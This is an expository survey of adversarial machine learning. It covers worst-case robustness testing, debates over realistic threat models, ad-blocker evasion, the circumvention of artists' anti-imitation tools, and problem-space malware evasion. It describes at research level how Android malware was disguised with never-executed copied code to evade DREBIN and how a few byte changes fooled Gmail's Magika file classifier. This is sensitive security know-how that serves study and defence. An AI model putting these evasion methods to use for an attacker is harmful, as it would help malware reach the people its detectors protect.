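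Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, deliberately looked for such weak points. They took training images that a reference model did not separate well from another class, gave them the wrong label, and trained a model with a standard defence. With 1% of the training images relabelled, a small change could restore the original label for 91.1% of those the model had learned to mislabel. An ordinary attack with the same budget succeeded on 36.8% of correctly classified images. The gap shows how much an average can differ from the rate on particular images, but 91.1% isn't an estimate for natural images, because the test planted the errors and then pushed the model back towards the correct labels.

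### Finding rare failures

Carlini and colleagues' case for using attacks to find rare failures is largely arithmetic. Suppose a system fails on one random trial in a billion. The probability that a million trials include at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 0.000000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.0009995,

or just under 0.1%. Random testing would almost certainly give this system the same perfect result as one that never fails. An even chance of seeing one failure would take about 693 million trials. A search that follows the gradient can find the failure much sooner, provided that the gradient leads to it.

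This matters for a self-driving car's vision system even if no one ever attacks it, because the car will meet conditions its designers didn't foresee. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the argument to language models, where worst-case tests can show how a model behaves independently of any particular attack.

Attacks can also measure how far models fall short of people. Image classifiers come close to human accuracy on ordinary photographs and exceed it on some tasks, yet an adversary can often reduce their accuracy to that of random guessing. Carlini and colleagues take this as a sign that machines and people make decisions in fundamentally different ways. They also note that people appear vulnerable to some adversarial images when they have little time to look, so the size of the gap depends partly on the conditions under which people are tested.

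### When no attack succeeds

Carlini and colleagues write that if a powerful adversary can't make a system misbehave, that is strong evidence that unforeseen randomness won't either. Part of this follows logically, because if no change within ε causes an error on a given image, then no random change within ε does. But an experiment only shows that a particular search found no change that causes an error.

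A weak attack can only understate the risk, whereas a random sample in ordinary testing is as likely to overstate the error rate as to understate it. Uesato and colleagues showed how much a weak attack can understate the risk.

Researchers retested several published defences with a stronger or better-suited attack. Some of these defences worked by making gradients useless, for example by adding a processing step that gradients couldn't pass through. The new attack didn't need a gradient. It made two copies of the image, added a random pattern to one and subtracted the same pattern from the other, then compared the model's outputs. Averaging these comparisons over many patterns gave a good direction in which to change the image.

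| Defence | Accuracy under the original kind of attack | Accuracy under the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | 75% | below 10% |
| High-level Guided Denoiser | 75% | 0% |
| Random processing of the image | 36% | below 1% |
| Adversarial training | 47% | slightly below 47% |

The first three defences made errors harder to find without removing many of them. Accidents don't depend on gradients, so anyone who trusted the original figures would have overestimated the protection against both accidents and attackers. Only adversarial training kept nearly all of its measured accuracy.

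A mathematical proof can give a result that does not depend on which attack is used. Jung and Szyller also study certified defences, which guarantee (in some cases with a stated probability) that no change to a particular image within a set limit will alter the model's answer. The guarantee covers only that image and limit.

The limit often excludes ordinary accidents. For example, a model might withstand every change of total length up to 2 to a 224-by-224 colour photograph with brightness values from 0 to 1. Noise of about 0.01 per value, or two to three levels on the 255-level scale, has a total length of 0.01 × √150,528, or about 3.9. Most people would hardly notice this noise, but it is outside the guarantee. Fog, a turned camera or a dirty lens changes the image far more. Passing a test under the standard rules is therefore evidence about accidents only to the extent that they resemble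 the permitted changes.

### When an attack succeeds

A successful attack proves that an error exists but not that noise is likely to cause it. *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?* (Olivier and Raj, 2023) describes an imaginary defence that removes 99% of the harmful changes around every image. A model with this defence would still have a worst-case accuracy of zero, because at least one harmful change always remains.

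One proposed measure of sensitivity is how hard the harmful changes are to find. A program limits the attack to a randomly placed part of the permitted changes and enlarges that part until the attack succeeds. The larger the part has to be, the rarer the harmful changes are likely to be. Most of the defences that strong attacks had already broken did not reduce the number of harmful changes. Some other training methods reduced it without visibly affecting worst-case accuracy.

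*How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?* (Rossolini, 2026) compared attacks with random noise of the same size. In one test, Rossolini tried up to 700,000 random changes to each correctly classified image and counted the image as a failure if any of them caused an error. Attacks still caused errors on far more images, except when ε was large.

The main experiment used 2,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and four trained networks. Rossolini mixed the direction of each attack's change with random noise and rescaled the mixture to the attack's size. The number κ sets how close the mixture is to the attack, from pure noise at κ = 0 to almost the attack itself at very large values. Rossolini then measured how often 256 such mixtures caused errors.

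Rossolini chose the fourth root of the number of input values, about 19 for these images, as a reference point for noise-like changes. The random part has a typical length of about 388 on the same scale. The results below are for ResNet-50, a widely used image network, with changes of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255.

| Attack | Success rate | Error rate at κ ≈ 19 | κ at which a quarter of the mixtures cause errors |
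|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent, 20 steps | 100% | 3.1% | 165 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 90.9% | 14.4% | 33 |
| Rossolini's noise-based attack | 99.5% | 17.8% | 26 |

Projected gradient descent, which takes many small gradient steps while staying within ε, had the highest success rate because it found very narrow regions of error. The older one-step method failed more often, but the errors it found persisted under much more noise. The ranking by success rate is therefore almost the reverse of the ranking by error rate among noisy mixtures. Results for the other three networks were similar.

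Even 3.1% probably overstates the risk from real noise. Pure noise leans towards any one direction by only about 1 on the scale of κ, so it would essentially never reach 19 by chance. Rossolini's comparison also supports some caution. The images most at risk under pure noise were also the most at risk at low κ, but this agreement was already falling quickly around the reference value.

Rossolini also found that when the mixture was close to pure noise, the images at high risk were mostly ones the network had been unsure about from the start. The network's confidence may therefore help identify images that noise could affect, although it is a poor guide to safety under attack.

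The sensible way to test a model against a common kind of noise is to apply the noise and count the errors. Attacks are more useful when the failures are too rare to count, but an attack's success rate isn't the probability of an accident.

### Useful but fragile patterns

The linear account explains how small changes add up, but it doesn't explain why networks give weight to patterns that people can't see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that many of these patterns help to identify objects. Training rewards correct answers, so a network uses any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not a person would notice it.

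"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any number computed from the image, such as a measure of how furry it looks. If each image x has a label y of 1 or −1, a feature g is useful when the average of y × g(x) is clearly above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every image.

The 1,000-input model illustrates how a feature can be useful but not robust. Suppose that in cat pictures each input is, on average, 0.002 higher if its weight is positive and 0.002 lower if its weight is negative, and that dog pictures have the opposite pattern. Cats then score 0.2 on average and dogs −0.2. If the inputs otherwise vary independently by about 0.01, the scores vary by about 0.03, so the model is almost never wrong. But changing every input by 0.004 in the direction that lowers the score gives the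 average cat the score of the average dog.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They started with an image, say of a dog, and picked a new class at random, say cat. They changed the image slightly so that an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then relabelled it as a cat. To a person, the resulting training set looked randomly labelled.

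They then trained a new network on it and tested this network on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs, which it classified with good accuracy. The visible content of the training images had no connection with the labels, so the network couldn't have learned this from it. The network must have learned from the small changes, so the changes contained patterns that also occur in real cats.

In a second experiment, they tried to remove the fragile patterns. For each training image, they started with an unrelated image and adjusted it until an adversarially trained network represented the two in nearly the same way. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way was fairly resistant to attack. When they used an ordinary network to build the images instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no resistance. The fragility therefore came at least partly from the data, not just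 the training method.

This would also explain why attacks transfer, since two networks trained on similar images will find similar patterns. It doesn't show that every adversarial example works this way, and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran had constructed some from which a new model could learn nothing useful.

Researchers also disagree about whether such patterns are real properties of objects or artefacts of how the images were processed. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses this question and describes experiments in which people, shown certain adversarial images, agreed with the machine's labels well above chance. People may therefore be able to perceive at least some of the patterns, if only partly.

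Researchers who study distribution shift, where the data a model is used on differs from its training data, replied in 2019 that the finding was one case of a problem they already knew about, which is that models rely on superficial patterns that hold in the training data and may fail elsewhere. For example, a network could identify half of the ImageNet test images after a filter had removed everything but fine detail, leaving images that looked plain grey to people.

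They warned that adversarial training makes a model less dependent on some fragile patterns but can make it more dependent on others. In one test, it improved resistance to fine-grained noise but reduced accuracy on foggy images from 85.7% to 55.3%. This is evidence against treating worst-case accuracy within ε as a general measure of reliability, since the defence that raised it made the model worse in weather that drivers meet. Both sides of the debate agreed that changes within a small norm limit are only a small part of what models should withstand.

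Gorton and Lewis (2025) proposed a different explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. If a network stores three features in two dimensions, for instance, at least two of them must overlap, and a change to one can disturb the other. An attacker could combine many such small disturbances.

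In small artificial models, Gorton and Lewis found that changing the amount of superposition changed the model's robustness, and that adversarial training changed the amount of superposition. In the image network ResNet18, they tested only the effect of adversarial training on superposition. The evidence that superposition makes models less robust is therefore stronger for the artificial models than for networks in practical use.

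The two explanations may be compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) suggests that adversarial training makes a network drop its fragile features, which leaves fewer features to fit into the same space. In an artificial dataset where the researchers knew which features were fragile, the network dropped exactly those. Researchers don't have this information for natural photographs, and it is still unclear why adversarial examples arise in ordinary image networks.

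## Do small-perturbation attacks match any real attacker?

Many researchers who studied small changes to images presented their work as security research. Gilmer and colleagues quote one defence paper that called such changes a "major security concern in real-world applications" of neural networks. They ask who would carry out the attacks such papers defend against.

### The argument against the standard rules

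They first say that anyone who studies a set of attack rules for the sake of security should be able to describe at least one plausible attacker who fits those rules. The attacker may be hypothetical, but researchers should favour cases based on real systems and incentives.

They then worked out which attacker the defence papers assumed. Few papers stated this clearly, but the experiments in more than fifty of them followed the standard rules, in which the attacker is given a random starting input and can change it by at most ε. The usual justification for the limit is that nobody should notice the change, but by 2018 most papers allowed visible changes.

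Next, they looked for a product or service whose attackers would need to make undetectable changes, but found no convincing example. Subtle changes often help attackers deny the attack or keep using it for longer. But if a subtle change fails, attackers can try a more obvious one or start from a different input. A defence that stops only subtle changes leaves both options open.

Gilmer and colleagues conclude that the standard rules have a weak security motivation, and suggest presenting research that follows them as a contribution to machine learning instead. They accept that a realistic case might turn up later, and want researchers to study it in practice if it does.

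Their second objection, which would hold even if someone found such a case, is that a norm is a poor measure of what people notice. If a picture of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, moves sideways by one pixel, every pixel changes by the full 255 levels, yet a viewer sees the same stripes. Two changes with the same norm can also look very different, such as a slight shift in brightness and an obvious blur.

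This second objection is now widely accepted. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, calls the set of changes within ε "a threat model, not a complete theory of perceptual similarity". *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) describes norm limits as a natural starting point but criticises them for treating every direction of change and every image alike.

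### Five action spaces

To replace the standard rules, Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they can submit.

| Action space | What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes nobody can detect | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, with any changes that keep its content | Pirated pay-per-view stream |
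| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks genuine to a person | Banned visitor facing cameras and guards |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain kind of content or does a certain job | Malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything | Stolen phone |

A pirate wants to restream a boxing match without the website's copyright software recognising it. The stream has to show that match, so the pirate can't pick a different starting video. But the viewers want the stream to stay up, so they will put up with visible changes such as a cropped picture or a wide border. Real pirates already make such changes, and some film a television screen.

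The banned visitor belongs to a group whose faces are all in a security database. The group wants to get any one member into a restricted area where cameras check faces and guards look for odd behaviour. The guards don't know the banned people by sight, so the group can choose which member goes and what disguise to use, as long as the result looks like a real person with a mostly uncovered face. The disguised face can differ from the original by any amount, because nobody at the entrance compares them.

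A malware author needs a program that does its damage and gets past a detector. The author can write a new program or rearrange an old one, and some viruses already encrypt their contents and vary the code that decrypts them. At least two defence papers assumed that the author makes only a few changes to the list of features that the detector extracts. Gilmer and colleagues find it implausible that malware authors, who care about those features only when changing them helps, would limit themselves this way.

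The phone thief wants to unlock a phone that recognises its owner's face. No one is watching, so the thief can hold up a mask, a model or anything else. The thief has to make a physical object, but Gilmer and colleagues treat that as a separate limit because it can apply to any of the five action spaces.

The same technology can belong in different rows depending on who is present. Suppose an attacker plays a recording that tells a voice assistant to unlock a door. The recording has to sound innocent only if someone is in the room. Even then, disguising it achieves little if the assistant answers aloud, "Unlocking the door".

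The strictest action space with a convincing example is therefore the pirate's, and it allows changes far beyond any usual ε.

### Signs, glasses, number plates and cheques

Defence papers sometimes gave examples of attackers. Gilmer and colleagues examined the common ones and asked what each attacker would choose to do.

The best-known example is a subtly altered stop sign, which is meant to make self-driving cars crash at a junction. Designing the alteration takes expertise, and it may not work on the car's actual model. An attacker could instead knock the sign over, put a bag over it or cover it with a picture of another sign. Knocking it over works against every model, from every angle and in any light. Even the published physical attacks used conspicuous stickers.

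Even without attackers, wind blows signs down and some junctions lack signs they should have. A self-driving car must handle these cases safely, and one that does is also partly protected against misread signs. A classifier that resists tiny changes but misreads ordinary signs more often could easily make the car less safe.

One advantage of the subtle sign is that it might stay in place longer, because human drivers would still see a stop sign and be less likely to report it. But a sign with a few ordinary-looking scratches or stickers would avoid attention just as well as one with invisible changes. Carlini and colleagues, who list road signs among their examples, add that real attackers may have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars.

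In another common example, an attacker wears specially patterned glasses so that a face recognition system mistakes them for someone who is allowed in. If the checkpoint has a guard, the guard may compare the visitor with the photograph that the system returns. A good prosthetic disguise could fool both the system and the guard, whereas the glasses fool only the system. If the guard doesn't compare faces, the attacker only has to avoid looking suspicious, and the change to their appearance still doesn't need to be small.

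A driver might alter a number plate so that traffic cameras misread it. A small change has some appeal because police might not notice it if they stop the car for another reason. But people can review the camera's photographs, and anyone who receives the wrong fine can challenge it in court. The driver would do better with a method that also defeats human reviewers, such as simulated mud, a retractable cover or a spray sold to overexpose photographs of the plate.

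The last example is a cheque altered so that a cash machine reads a larger amount than the one written on it. When a bank employee looks at the image, they notice the mismatch and the bank reverses the payment. An ordinary forgery may go undetected for longer because people also see the false amount.

In the last three examples, a person may check the model's answer, and a change that affects only the model won't deceive that person. The argument is weaker where nobody checks. Gilmer and colleagues also call their scenarios sketches, and they didn't interview attackers or study incidents for them.

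Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) later reached a similar view in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, drawing on a full-access security study of deployed systems with millions of users. They wrote that the adversarial examples most common in the literature are not a significant concern for such systems, and that much less sophisticated attacks are more likely and just as hard to stop. This is informed testimony more than a measurement, because they don't identify the systems or count attacks.

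### Submitting unaltered inputs

Gilmer and colleagues propose a simple check on any set of attack rules, the "test-set attack". The attacker submits an unmodified input and hopes the model gets it wrong. If the rules allow more than one attempt, the attacker keeps submitting ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong.

Suppose an attacker submits ordinary inputs until the classifier mislabels one. If the classifier mislabels 5% of such inputs and each attempt is a fresh random draw, the average number of attempts until the first error is 1/0.05, or 20, and the chance of at least one error in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If a defence against small changes raises the ordinary error rate to 10%, the average falls to 10 attempts. Many of the reviewed defences raised test error, which made the defended models more vulnerable to this attack than a model with no defence.

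Some people fool image classifiers for fun. "Not Hotdog" is a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog. Users posted pictures that had fooled it, including a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume. They presumably had no special knowledge of machine learning and didn't try to hide anything.

The attack works only for someone who is free to switch inputs. The pirate who needs to show one particular boxing match doesn't benefit from getting a different video through. The error must also help the attacker, and a malware author gains nothing when a detector flags a harmless program. A website may also ban a user after the first few failures. With three attempts, the chance of success in the 5% error example is only about 14%.

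The paper records a disagreement between Ian Goodfellow and his co-authors about how test error relates to security. His co-authors wrote that a classifier which makes mistakes over a larger part of the attacker's options should only be easier to attack. Goodfellow replied that security depends on whether an attacker can find the errors easily, repeat them and use them against other models, and that the amount of space the errors take up usually doesn't matter.

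The digit network that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked in 2014 had a test error of about 1%, so the test-set attack would take about 100 attempts on average. For a given digit and ε, the fast gradient sign method produces one altered image, a single point with no volume, yet that image usually fooled the network. An attacker with access to the gradient, or to a good enough substitute model, would much prefer this method to random attempts.

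Goodfellow's objection weakens the claim that a rise in test error always makes a model less secure. It doesn't show that attackers would keep to small changes, because an easily repeated error is just as useful to them when the change is obvious. Goodfellow recommended choosing a model under conditions that approximate its actual use, including how often an attacker will be present. Carlini and colleagues similarly write that if attacks are rare and do little harm, any loss of ordinary accuracy may be unacceptable.

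Ordinary test errors and errors caused by small changes to the input can also be linked. In earlier work on an artificial dataset, Gilmer and others proved that even a small test error limits how well a model can resist small changes. Networks trained on that data were already close to the limit, so they could have become much more robust only by making far fewer ordinary errors. An adversary could reliably find errors even when the test error was below one in 100 million. Nobody had shown that the same limit holds for photographs.

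### A strong defence and a line across a digit

Gilmer and colleagues also tested a good defence against an attacker who ignores ε. They chose an adversarially trained network by Aleksander Madry and others, which classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. It was built to resist changes of up to 0.3 to every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Many researchers had tried and failed to break it within those limits.

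They had in mind someone who wants to harass another person by posting an intimate picture of them, and has to get it past a filter. The victim must remain recognisable, but the picture can otherwise look heavily edited. For images of digits, the equivalent rule is that people must still be able to read the number.

The first attack changed only the background around the digit. A pixel counted as background if it was more than two steps, moving horizontally or vertically, from every pixel brighter than 0.7. The attack could set background pixels to any value, and it reduced the network's accuracy to 0%.

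The second attack drew a line across the image in a random direction. It used no information about the network except its answers, and tried new lines until one caused an error. The median number of queries was 6. If every line had the same chance of success, that chance would be between about 11% and 13%.

The defence was never meant to stop these attacks, and Gilmer and colleagues say the result didn't surprise them. Its designers also couldn't fix the problem by choosing a larger ε, because a limit wide enough to include the background changes would also let the attacker turn one digit into another. The network would then have to give the same answer for both digits.

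The experiment used small grey digits in place of photographs, so the figures don't measure how often such an attack would get past a real filter. They show that a model can withstand years of expert attacks under the standard rules and still fail against someone who draws lines at random.

### Is resistance to small changes necessary?

Carlini and colleagues defend research on small changes by arguing that resisting them is almost certainly necessary for security, though not sufficient. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) expresses mathematically why it isn't sufficient. If 90% of inputs keep their correct label under every permitted change, then, under certain conditions, an attack limited to those changes can succeed on at most 10%. The guarantee doesn't cover jailbreaks and prompt injection, which go beyond the permitted changes.

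Robustness to small perturbations is necessary for stopping a real attacker if that attacker can make every change the standard rules allow. For example, a pirate trying to get a video of a boxing match past copyright software can edit the file directly, so the pirate can use any tiny change that fools the software. Being able to crop the picture as well only gives the pirate more options.

According to Evtimov and colleagues, most relevant attackers can't make small changes to a model's inputs, and they aren't limited to small changes either. For example, someone standing in front of a security camera can't raise the brightness of one pixel by two levels, but can wear a disguise. A model might fail badly under small pixel changes and still resist every disguise that person could wear.

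Evtimov and colleagues also point out that anyone who can edit the pixels sent to a cloud service can usually replace the whole image. Such an attacker often has no need to keep the changes small. Small changes matter most to an attacker who controls the pixels but must keep the picture nearly intact.

Carlini and colleagues wrote "almost certainly", so they may have meant a pattern among existing models rather than a logical rule. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* gives some support for such a pattern. It reports that models less robust to small changes are often also more vulnerable to prompt injection, even though the guarantee no longer applies.

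Making a model more resistant to small changes in an image can also make it miss changes that alter what the image shows. Jacobsen (2019) studied this problem in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. For example, someone might edit a 3 until people read it as a 5, while the model still answers 3.

Training a model to ignore small changes to its input can make it give wrong answers when those changes alter the correct label. Suppose a model has one input, the correct label is A below 0.5 and B above it, and the training examples are at 0.2 and 0.6. An ordinary model could put its threshold at 0.5 and make no errors. A model required to give the same answer when either example changes by up to 0.19 must answer B from 0.6 down to 0.41. An attacker can then move the example at 0.6 to 0.45, where the correct label is A, and the model will still answer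 B.

Jacobsen found that image classifiers trained to resist small changes were more vulnerable than undefended ones to attacks that change an image's content without changing the classifier's answer. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports the same for MNIST digits. The more robust a model was to small changes, the more often it disagreed with people about images whose content had changed. Even models designed for perturbation limits below 0.1 did worse than undefended ones.

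A model's failure under the standard small-perturbation rules is a real warning when the attacker can control the input precisely. It is weaker evidence about other attackers, and a defence that removes this failure may introduce other failures.

### Advertisements and visual ad blockers

In *AdVersarial*, published a few months after Gilmer and colleagues' challenge, Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018) proposed an example that they said fitted the standard setting perfectly.

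Most ad blockers look for known web addresses and patterns in a page's code. Websites respond by rearranging the code. Facebook, for instance, repeatedly scrambled the code behind its "Sponsored" label, but the label looked the same to users. Some developers therefore began building blockers that recognise advertisements by how they look on the page.

An advertising network that wants to beat such a blocker is in an unusual position. It has to display its client's current advertisement, so it can't try different ones until one gets through, and it doesn't want to spoil the page for users. Because the blocker runs on the user's computer, the network can download a copy and study it in full.

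Tramèr and colleagues attacked seven visual detectors, some of them taken from existing blockers and others built to imitate them. These are four of their results:

| Detector | Change made by the attacker | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Image matching that looks for the AdChoices logo, a common mark on advertisements | Up to 3 blank rows or columns added to the logo | 100% |
| Percival, which classifies images as the browser draws them | Up to 2 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel | 100% |
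| Page detector, attacked by the website | A 99% transparent pattern over the whole page | 100% |
| Page detector, attacked by the advertising network | One reusable pattern on advertisements on BBC.com, up to 4 levels per pixel | 95% |

The page detector was the hardest target because its input is a screenshot that several parties help create. The advertising network controls only its own ad and doesn't know what will appear around it. Tramèr and colleagues therefore searched for a single pattern that worked across many pages and ads. Using one pattern also makes the attack practical, since nobody has to compute a new one for every page view.

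The ad-blocking example is fairly strong evidence that small-perturbation attacks can match a real attacker. The commercial conflict is real, and the attacker has to use a given input and has a good reason to keep changes unnoticeable. The usual alternatives also look worse. Removing the advertisement's label could break rules on deceptive advertising, and scrambling the page's code doesn't affect a blocker that looks only at the rendered page.

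The ad-blocking example doesn't fully justify the standard rules, though. The image-matching detector resists small-norm changes by design, but adding a few blank rows defeated it without visible effect. Tramèr and colleagues used small norms because they are enough to keep a change invisible, not because the attacker is limited to them. A website can also alter the rest of the page and leave the advertisement untouched.

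An ad network might also accept a faint visible texture if nothing subtler would get an advertisement past the blocker, since otherwise the user would never see it. The network is therefore closer to the pirate than to an attacker whose changes must be undetectable, though it has a much stronger preference for subtlety. The attacks were also laboratory demonstrations, whereas the evasion that Tramèr and colleagues observed on real websites relied on changes to page code.

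For a developer of visual ad blockers, a blocker that fails under small changes clearly has a security problem. Resisting those changes would not be enough to call it secure, because attackers could still add blank rows or change the page in other ways.

### Artists who alter their own pictures

Some artists use small perturbations to protect their work. A person can further train an image generator on a few pictures by one artist and then produce new pictures in that artist's style. *Glaze* (2023) describes a tool that artists can run on their pictures before posting them online, to make this imitation fail.

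The tool first makes a copy of the picture in a clearly different style, such as Van Gogh's. It then searches for a slight change to the original that makes an image model represent the picture much like the copy. People still see the artist's own style, but a generator trained on the altered pictures learns a mixture of the two styles, which makes this a form of poisoning.

The artist, like the advertising network, must use a particular picture and wants it to look almost unchanged. The tool limits the change using LPIPS, a measure designed to follow human perception, instead of a norm. To choose the limit, the developers showed 1,156 artists pairs of original and altered pictures and asked whether they would post the altered ones.

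More than 92% of the artists were willing to accept the changes at a limit of 0.05, and about a third still were at 0.2, where the changes were clearly visible. Some said that losing their style to imitators would be worse than a drop in image quality. More than 80% said they already used watermarks or low-resolution copies, which spoil a picture more. Most artists therefore strongly prefer changes that are nearly invisible, but not all of them insist on it.

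The order of events also reverses the standard rules, in which the model is fixed before the attacker looks for a change that fools it. An artist has to alter the picture first, and the imitator can then choose a model and a training method. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) showed how much this order matters in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, which tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, against imitators who used only simple methods and existing software.

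Glaze became noticeably weaker when Hönig and colleagues switched to another common training program, without trying to defeat it. A more effective method added random noise to the protected pictures and then ran them through a program that enlarges images and fills in detail. People compared the resulting imitations with ones made from unprotected pictures, and their judgments showed that all three tools were easy to bypass. Hönig and colleagues consider this weakness inherent, because an artist can't update the protection on a picture that someone has already downloaded.

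The Glaze team replied that imperfect protection is still worth having, as it is with spam filters and antivirus software. They confirmed that the method seriously weakened their first version, but said it often damaged the pictures too, especially faces and textured art. They released an update and expected artists to protect their pictures again as the tool improved. Updates help protect new work and pictures nobody has copied yet, but not copies an imitator already has.

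Later work strengthened the case against relying on these tools. LightShed, presented in 2025, is a program trained on publicly available examples of protected images. It identified images protected by NightShade, a related tool, with 99.98% accuracy and then removed the protection. The University of Cambridge, where LightShed's first author studies, says the researchers intended it as a call for better tools, not an attack on the existing ones. Glaze and NightShade together had more than 8.8 million downloads by the time LightShed was presented.

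Artists' tools therefore show that many people have a practical reason to make small changes to particular images. But they are poor evidence that defences against small changes improve security, because here such a defence would benefit the imitator. A generator unaffected by small perturbations would learn the artist's style from the protected pictures just as it would from the originals.

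## Can the attack be carried out on real files, messages and objects?

Artists who protect their pictures from image generators directly edit the pixels that the model takes as input, but many attackers lack this control. A malware author, for example, writes a program, which the detector converts into a list of numbers for the model. An attack is realisable if the attacker can turn the numbers it requires into a program that runs, traffic that reaches its target or a sign that a camera can record.

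### Feature space and problem space

In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019), Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues call the set of real objects the problem space and the set of numerical feature lists the feature space. A feature mapping φ turns an object z into its features, x = φ(z). A feature-space attacker looks for a change δ that makes the model misclassify x + δ, while a problem-space attacker has to produce a real object that the model misclassifies. Finding an object whose features are x + δ is called the inverse feature-mapping problem, and it may have no solution.

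Suppose a network monitor records that a computer sent ten packets over 9 seconds, with an average gap of 1 second. An attacker following the gradient might try to raise the duration to 12 seconds and cut the average gap to 0.8 seconds. No ten packets can have both values, because nine gaps of 0.8 seconds add up to only 7.2 seconds. In other cases the object can exist but is useless to the attacker. Deleting an app's permission to send text messages might lower its malware score, but that doesn't help an attacker whose malware makes money by sending them.

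The problem hardly arises for digital images or email, because an attacker can set each pixel or type each word directly. Software is much harder to modify this way, because there is usually no formula for turning a list of features back into a program, and no gradient for choosing which line of code to change.

Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a real attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists within the limits that reality places on the features. A defender who rules out every such feature-space attack is therefore safe, but only if the limits used are the real ones. Ruling out attacks within a small ε isn't enough against malware authors, who can make larger changes. A successful feature-space attack guarantees a real one only if the attacker can also produce every permitted combination of features, which malware authors can seldom do.

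### Four conditions for a malicious app

An attacker might write a torch app that secretly sends expensive text messages and try to get it past DREBIN, an Android malware classifier. DREBIN checks which permissions, web addresses and other components an app contains, adds up their weights, and labels the app malware if the total is above zero. Pierazzi and colleagues built an attack on DREBIN and set out four conditions that any such attack must meet.

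The attacker first needs a set of available transformations, which are changes that a program can make automatically. Pierazzi and colleagues' tool only adds code, since removing code could break the malware. For each feature to be added, it finds working code in a harmless app that uses the feature, then copies that code along with everything it calls and the statements that prepare its inputs.

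The changes must also preserve the app's function. The torch app still has to send its messages, and its users shouldn't notice anything new. The tool therefore puts the copied code behind a condition that is always false, so the code never runs.

Before classifying an app, a defender can delete code that never runs, which would also delete the harmless-looking features. To resist this, the tool uses conditions whose outcome its author knows but that a program inspecting the code can't easily work out. An earlier attack on Android classifiers only added lines to the file in which an app declares its permissions and components. A defender can undo much of that by ignoring permissions that the code never uses.

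Finally, the app has to look plausible to an analyst who opens it. In early trials the tool tended to add too many permissions, which would look odd in a torch app. Pierazzi and colleagues let each copied piece add at most one new permission, and excluded permissions that Android lists as dangerous.

Meeting these conditions also changes features that the attacker did not mean to change. Suppose the torch app scores 1.0 and its author adds two features with weights of −0.6 each. These alone would lower the score to −0.2, and the app would pass. But the code for one of them also needs a component with a weight of 0.3, so the real app scores 0.1. DREBIN still classifies it as malware, and the author has to add a third piece of code.

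The finished app has features x + δ + η, where η is the side effects, which can raise or lower the score. The tool estimates these side effects beforehand by inserting each piece into a nearly empty app and recording everything that comes with it. It then adds the most helpful pieces to the malware until the score is low enough.

Pierazzi and colleagues tested the tool on malware from a collection of about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. DREBIN initially caught 5,330 of the malicious apps in the test set, and a hardened version caught 4,108. The tool produced an evasive version of every one of these apps it could process without crashing. Adding the code usually took less than 100 seconds per app and never more than about 33 minutes.

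The hardened classifier spreads its weights more evenly, so an attacker has to change more features to evade it. The tool did have to change more, but the resulting apps were about as ordinary in size and structure as those that evaded the original classifier. When a program makes the changes, twenty more may take the attacker almost no extra effort, so counting changed features overstated the strength of the defence.

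These results assume an attacker who knows everything about the classifier. Pierazzi and colleagues checked that the altered apps installed and started on a simulated phone, but didn't test every function. To assess whether the apps were plausible, they relied on the copied code having come from real apps and on a comparison of statistics. They didn't ask analysts to judge the results.

Other published attacks also fall short of these conditions. One attack on speech recognition still worked after MP3 compression, but not when the audio was played through the air. Patterned glasses fooled face recognition, but their success depended on the lighting and the distance to the camera. An attack on a Windows malware detector added bytes to the end of a program, where a defender could simply cut them off.

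### Malware sent through Gmail

Evading one classifier doesn't necessarily get malware past a whole security system. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) studied this in Gmail in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*. Gmail first checks attachments for signs of known malware. A model called Magika, along with some simpler checks, then identifies each file's type and sends the file to a specialised scanner. Magika doesn't detect malware itself, but if it misidentifies a PDF, the file may never reach the PDF scanner.

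Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, from its beginning, middle and end. Google had published the model, so an attacker could compute gradients on an exact copy.

| Target | Restriction on the attacker | Bytes changed | Files misidentified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Magika | None | 5 | 90% |
| Original Magika | File must keep its format and function | 13 | 90% |
| Defended model | Attacker doesn't know a secret key | 50 | 20% |

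The second result covers seven common formats, including PDF, ZIP and Word files. The attack changed only bytes that other software ignores or tolerates, such as comments in a PDF or file names in a ZIP archive. With more changes, it succeeded on every file.

These rates are for fooling Magika. To test the whole system, Nasr and colleagues sent themselves one malicious PDF, chosen because popular antivirus scanners didn't recognise it. They also had to remove the ".pdf" from its name, because Gmail otherwise sent it straight to the PDF scanner. The altered file arrived and still opened in the PDF viewer on a Linux computer. This shows that the weakness could let malware through, but not how often.

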